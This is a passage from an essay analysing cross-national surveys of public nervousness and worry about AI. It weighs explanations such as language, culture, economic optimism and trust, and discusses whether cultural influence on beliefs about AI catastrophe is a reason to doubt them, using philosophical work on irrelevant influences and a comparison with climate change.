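| Trust in government to regulate AI | under 1% | 50% |

Language group is the only factor here that accounts for much of the difference in nervousness. On average, 65% of people were nervous in the six English-speaking countries, compared with 47% in the other 26. Income makes almost no difference. An average of 45% were nervous in the high-income countries where English is not the main language, compared with 49% in the middle-income countries.

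Income, region, economic hopes and trust are all much more closely connected with excitement than with worry. This may explain why the survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG seems to show that people in rich countries are more worried. Melbourne Business School reports that worry is the dominant emotion in many advanced economies and optimism in emerging ones, and that 39% of people in advanced economies trust AI, compared with 57% in emerging ones. Worry can become the dominant emotion in a country just because fewer people there are optimistic.

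People's tendency to agree with survey statements probably inflates the economic figure, and economic hopes are also hard to measure. According to Stanford HAI, more than 60% of people in both Japan and South Korea said in 2025 that AI would create more jobs than it eliminates, while about two-thirds of Americans and Canadians expected the opposite. These answers support the economic explanation for low fear in both Asian countries. But in Pew's 2026 survey, South Koreans were among the most likely in the world to expect AI to reduce jobs.

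The strong result for language also has a weakness, because researchers single out the English-speaking countries partly after noticing how nervous they are, and a group chosen for that reason will seem to explain nervousness well. The result also doesn't show that English-language debate is the cause. All six countries share books, films and legal traditions as well as news, and Britain once ruled or settled the other five.

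Survey methods are unlikely to explain negative views of AI, at least in the United States. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five high-quality surveys with different wording and found more negative than positive views in all of them, though the wording changed the size of the gap.

### Why 32 countries are too few

Including all these factors in one statistical model, the usual way to separate them, works badly here because they are correlated across countries. All six English-speaking countries are rich and Western, so the group has no poor or Asian country that would help isolate the effect of language. India and South Africa have large English-language presses, but most people there speak another language at home.

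The more closely one factor follows the others, the less precisely a model can estimate its effect. The margin of error grows by a factor of

1 ÷ √(1 − R²)

where R² is the share of the variation in one factor that the others predict. Suppose that language, region and trust together predict 80% of the differences in income. The margin of error for income is then 2.2 times as wide as it would be if the factors were unrelated. In effect, the 32 countries provide only as much information about income as six or seven unrelated ones would (32 × 0.2 = 6.4).

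Five yes-or-no factors can combine in 32 ways, so a survey of 32 countries could at best include each combination once. In practice, countries fall into a few clusters, and those in the same cluster influence each other. Australians and New Zealanders see some of the same news and films, so their similar scores are not two independent pieces of evidence. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, who raised it about customs that neighbouring societies had copied from each other.

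Survey quality also varies with income, because most of the countries where Ipsos reaches mainly the "connected" part of the population are poorer. In a model, the effect of an unusual sample could therefore look like the effect of being poor. Gallup plans to cover 140 countries, which will reduce this problem and add poorer countries where English is an official language. But those countries will still differ from Canada in history and media as well as income.

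### Predictions and results

The exposure explanation fits nervousness best, though a culture specific to English-speaking countries would fit the same averages. Economic optimism is the best fit for excitement. The table adds the individual country cases and AI researchers, and each explanation clearly fails in at least one of these cases.

| Explanation | Prediction | Fits | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
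| English-language debate | English speakers worry most, especially about extinction | Nervousness in all six English-speaking countries; similar fear of catastrophe among AI researchers from Asia and the West | Nigeria's enthusiasm; calm in Denmark; France close to the United States on extinction |
| Culture | Countries with a shared tradition answer alike, whatever their income | English-speaking countries; Chinese and European American views on controlling AI | South Korea far more excited than Japan; researchers from Asia no less worried about catastrophe |
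| Economic optimism | Worry is lowest where hopes are highest | China and Nigeria, hopeful and fairly calm; Canada, neither | India and Thailand, hopeful but nervous; Japan, calm without high hopes |
| Trust in government | Worry is highest where trust is lowest | United States, Canada, Britain, Indonesia, Poland | Japan and South Korea, calm with low trust; India, Chile and Singapore, nervous with high trust |
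| General distress | People under stress worry more about AI too | Egypt and the Palestinian territories | The Netherlands |
| Survey methods | Gaps shrink or rankings change when the method changes | Japan, India, Italy and Thailand | United States, negative in all five of Roser's surveys |

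## What national differences say about cultural contingency

Cultural contingency is the idea that people hold a belief because of their culture and would not hold it in another. Worry about AI is highest in rich Western countries, but the surveys have not established that culture causes the national differences. Even if they had, it would not follow that AI catastrophe is a Western fantasy. Someone who calls fear of AI cultural could mean at least three different things.

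### Three claims about culture and worry

The most modest claim is that the number of worried people depends on culture. Surveys could support it by finding national differences that remain when researchers ask everyone the same question and compare people with similar incomes and knowledge of the debate. The high nervousness in English-speaking countries is some support, though nobody has separated the effect of their culture from that of their news coverage. Other evidence suggests that attitudes are not very stable. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *A digital world* (2022) found that people in low-income regions were the most wary of harm from AI in 2021, whereas Gallup found the most worry in rich Western countries in 2026. The questions were different, but if the pattern did reverse in five years, a lasting cultural attitude can't explain the reversal.

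Another claim is that culture affects the form worry takes: which danger people think of, how strongly they feel about it and whether they believe others feel the same. Two countries could have the same share of people worried and differ in all of these. The best evidence would come from open-ended questions whose answers researchers read in the original language. Surveys already suggest some such differences, such as the focus on jobs in India and on system failure in Japan.

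Polls cannot establish the boldest claim, that nothing about AI itself justifies the worry. They measure what people believe, but whether an AI system could escape human control depends on the system and the people running it. If every Canadian and no Japanese person expected a catastrophe, culture might completely explain the difference, and the Canadians could still be right.

Surveys could at most show that people's worry is a poor guide to the danger. Researchers could give one random group a careful argument that AI might cause a catastrophe, and another group an argument with an obvious flaw. If both arguments raised worry equally, the amount of worry in a country would be weak evidence that the case for worry is good. The danger could still be real, because people can believe something true for bad reasons.

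One way to defend the boldest claim is to deny that any risk exists apart from culture. The handbook chapter *Risk and Culture* (2016) argues that "all risk is perceived" because risk concerns the future, the future exists only in the imagination, and culture shapes the imagination. On this view, fear of AI has no basis outside culture, but neither does fear of floods or confidence that AI is safe. However, expectations about the future can turn out right or wrong, and some flood forecasters are right more often than others.

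### How culture selects dangers

The 2016 chapter takes its title from *Risk and Culture* (1982), in which the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky tried to explain why concern about pollution had spread so suddenly in the West, especially in the United States. A review in The New York Review of Books describes one of their examples, a people in Zaire who suffered from fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites but singled out only three dangers for worry and intervention. The diseases they worried less about were still real, so culture can determine which dangers get attention without making any of them up.

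Readers can easily miss that distinction. The library catalogue WorldCat summarises Douglas and Wildavsky as arguing that many Americans' concern about the environment "is not justified rationally" but comes from cultural biases and environmentalists' political goals. This summary combines an explanation of why Americans worry with a judgement about whether they should. Making that judgement requires measuring the pollution and its effects.

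According to the theory that the legal scholar Dan Kahan describes in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, people tend to believe in dangers that support their preferred way of organising society. Those who value equality and solidarity often distrust commerce, so they readily believe that industry is harmful. Those who think people should fend for themselves tend to dismiss warnings about industry, because heeding them could mean restricting business. People who value hierarchy also tend to dismiss these warnings, which they see as an attack on the competence of those in charge.

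The theory suggests that egalitarians should worry more about AI than individualists do, because companies build most advanced AI. American liberals are now more concerned than conservatives about AI ending humanity, which fits the theory. But in 2023 the two groups were about equally concerned, and liberals presumably valued equality just as much then, so values alone can't explain a gap that opened in three years. Something, such as politicians or the news, must also have connected those values to AI.

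The theory is harder to apply to whole countries. Kahan and his colleagues measure values with statements that work reliably in American samples, but one of them is that discrimination against whites is now as common as discrimination against blacks. A Japanese person's answer would reveal little about how much they value hierarchy. The theory is also about disagreement between groups within a society, so it is better suited to explaining why Canadians disagree with each other than why Canada differs from China.

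Careful thinking does not necessarily weaken these influences. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016) reports that Americans who scored highest on measures of reflective thinking were the most polarised on climate change, fracking and concealed handguns. It attributes this to people using their reasoning skills to protect beliefs that matter to their group. If so, neither worried Canadians nor calm Chinese students can rule out cultural influence just by pointing out that they have thought hard about AI. But in the American dispute over whether climate change is real, one side is right, whatever its members' motives.

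### From variation to doubt

The argument that national differences should make worried people doubt themselves has five steps:

1. People in some countries worry more about AI catastrophe than people in others.
2. Culture causes this difference.
3. A person's culture has no bearing on whether AI will cause a catastrophe.
4. People should become less confident in a belief when they learn that something with no bearing on its truth led them to it.
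5. Worried people should therefore become less confident that AI could cause a catastrophe.

Surveys can support only the first two steps, and so far they support them weakly. Countries differ widely in nervousness about AI, but the gaps in worry about extinction are small or unmeasured. Exposure to debate about AI could explain these gaps just as well as culture could.

It matters which of the two is responsible, because a debate can give people reasons for their beliefs. In *You just believe that because*, the philosopher Roger White (2010) imagines believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and helps justify it. Similarly, a Canadian may fear AI because of an English-language article that contains good arguments. If so, Canadians and Japanese people differ partly because they have different evidence. A Canadian who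 fears AI only because of a childhood film has more reason to worry about where the belief came from.

Philosophers disagree most about the fourth step. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose to study at Oxford rather than Harvard largely on a whim. He was later disturbed to notice that Oxford graduates of his generation tended to accept a philosophical distinction that Harvard graduates tended to reject, although both had heard the same arguments. But upbringing and education influence nearly everything people believe, so if every such influence were a reason for doubt, people would have to doubt almost everything.

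Vavova proposes that people should revise a belief only as far as they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken, meaning a reason that doesn't depend on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. In one of her examples, a participant in an experiment finds data on pet therapy convincing, then learns that the experimenters used hidden images to push half of the participants towards that conclusion. The participant now has a 50% chance of being in that half, and can't dismiss the problem by saying that the data still looks convincing. A mere possibility of manipulation would not have been enough reason to revise the belief, because that possibility always exists.

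Learning that Canadians are more worried than Japanese people gives a Canadian much weaker grounds for doubt than the pet therapy case does. If the two publics disagree about the same question, at least one of them has misjudged the danger, but the difference does not show which. A closer parallel would be proof that newspapers published warnings about AI regardless of their quality. Even then, the Canadian should only become less confident, because AI may still be dangerous, just as pet therapy may still work.

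White thinks such cases are troubling mainly because they reveal disagreement with other intelligent people. Mogensen (2016) defends a similar view in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*. If they are right, it matters whether unworried people have considered the arguments for AI catastrophe and rejected them. Pollsters have hardly asked people in Japan or South Korea about extinction, so the lack of worry there is weak evidence of disagreement. The Chinese students who said AI was no threat to humanity are better evidence. AI researchers, who probably know the arguments better than most students, show no sign of a similar split between Asia and the West.

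Vavova replies that error doesn't require disagreement. If a dictator brainwashed everyone, the lack of dissent wouldn't be reassuring. Similarly, if films had given the whole world the same mistaken fear of AI, polls would find no national differences.

### Low worry needs explaining too

The same five-step argument applies to calm, so if a cultural cause is a reason to doubt worry, it is equally a reason to doubt calm. Official promotion may make Chinese people less afraid of AI, and hopes of economic growth may do the same in Nigeria. Neither is evidence about whether advanced AI would stay under human control. In Douglas and Wildavsky's theory, each way of life has a "risk portfolio" (quoted in Kahan) that hides some dangers and highlights others, so culture can shape calm as well as worry.

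Most people never think about most dangers, so the calm of people who have never considered AI catastrophe needs no explanation. But their calm is not evidence of safety, just as a homeowner's ignorance of radon is not evidence that the cellar is free of it. People who have considered the possibility and rejected it hold a belief, and their culture may have influenced that belief too.

The influences on one side may be more distorting than those on the other. In Vavova's discussion, Cohen could keep his opinion if he had independent evidence that Harvard students were more likely to be swayed by a charismatic teacher. A Canadian might point to Chinese censorship, and a Chinese person might point out that alarming stories attract readers in Canada. Each would need evidence that the influence in the other country was more distorting, and could not use their own view of AI as that evidence.

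Heavy promotion does weaken a country's worry as evidence in one respect. Someone might treat widespread worry as testimony, reasoning that millions of people would not be afraid of nothing. How much such testimony should change the odds that a danger is real depends on a ratio:

new odds = old odds × chance of seeing this worry if the danger is real ÷ chance of seeing it if the danger is not real

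If campaigners and newspapers would have made people equally worried whether or not AI was dangerous, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the worry is not evidence of danger. A belief that exists mainly where people promote it heavily therefore deserves less weight as independent testimony. This reduces only the weight given to the number of believers, and anyone can still examine their arguments. Likewise, if official promotion of AI would have kept people calm in either case, their calm is not evidence of safety.

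French people see about as much risk of an AI catastrophe as Americans do, and expectations of a rogue AI rose about as much in South Korea as in the United States. It is therefore also doubtful that people expect a catastrophe mainly where English-language promotion of the idea is heaviest. Discounting nervousness about AI products is easier to justify.

### Climate change as a comparison

Worry about climate change also varies greatly between countries, even though other evidence has established that the danger is real. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Alone together* (2026) reports results from more than 143,000 interviews that Gallup conducted in 140 countries and territories in 2025. Gallup asked respondents whether climate change was a very serious threat, a somewhat serious threat or no threat at all to people in their country over the next 20 years. The table shows some of the results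 beside the Ipsos figures on AI.

| Country | Climate change a "very serious" threat, 2025 | AI products make me nervous, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 63% | 41% |
| Italy | 58% | 45% |
| Britain | 53% | 62% |
| United States | 51% | 64% |
| France | 49% | 49% |
| India | 33% | 63% |
| China | 23% | 40% |

In the climate survey, Vietnam, at about 72%, is 49 points above China, its neighbour and fellow communist state. Canada and Japan are 36 points apart on nervousness about AI. The climate survey covers many more countries, so it is more likely to include extremes, and Gallup interviewed Chinese respondents online, which may have affected their answers. The gap between the United States and China is 28 points for climate change and 24 for AI.

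That gap reverses when "somewhat serious" answers are included, with 84% of Chinese respondents and 71% of Americans seeing climate change as a threat. The countries also differ in how worried people think others are. Only 10% of Americans thought most others in their country saw a very serious threat, although 51% saw one themselves. In China, 29% thought most others did, slightly more than the 23% who did themselves. No comparable question about AI catastrophe appears to exist.

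The table is also evidence against the idea that some nations are simply more anxious than others. Germans are more likely than Britons to see a very serious threat from climate change, but less likely to be nervous about AI. Douglas and Wildavsky's theory would predict this if it applied to countries. China is low on both measures. Vision of Humanity's *Lloyd's Register World Risk Poll Snapshot* reports that Chinese respondents in the 2019 poll also had little concern about the climate and were ready to welcome AI. Chinese calm about AI may therefore have a more general cause, such as trust in the government.

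Lloyd's Register Foundation found almost no correlation (0.06) between a country's vulnerability to climate change and the share of its people who saw it as a threat, even though greater danger would be a reasonable cause for greater concern. Opinion can also change much faster than the danger does. Between 2023 and 2025, the share who saw climate change as a very serious threat rose by 24 percentage points in Vietnam and fell by 29 in Tunisia.

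Large national differences in worry can occur whether a danger is real or exaggerated. Worry about global warming varies widely between countries, but it is not baseless, because scientists have measured the warming with instruments and the three warmest years on record are 2023, 2024 and 2025. Distrust of vaccines also varies widely, and in that case the less worried countries are closer to the truth.

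The comparison with climate change rebuts one argument against worrying about AI, but it isn't itself a reason to worry, because AI catastrophe has no equivalent of the temperature record.

### When countries agree

Agreement between countries does not confirm a view either. In the Public First poll, majorities in all six Western countries saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. If the six publics had reached that view independently, their agreement would be some evidence for it. But they answered just after prominent warnings in the news, which may have influenced all of them.

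A hypothetical example shows how much independence matters. Suppose a danger is equally likely to be real or not, and each public's judgement is right 60% of the time. Each independent judgement that the danger is real multiplies the odds by 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4), so six of them multiply the odds by about 11.4 and raise the probability from 50% to 92%. If all six publics are instead repeating one expert who is right 60% of the time, the probability rises only to 60%.

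AI researchers in Asia and the West may also give similar estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe because they have read the same papers. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they checked the arguments before accepting them. A survey could investigate this by asking researchers to explain their estimates. Similar estimates from Beijing and Berlin would be better evidence if the researchers gave different reasons than if they all cited the same paper.
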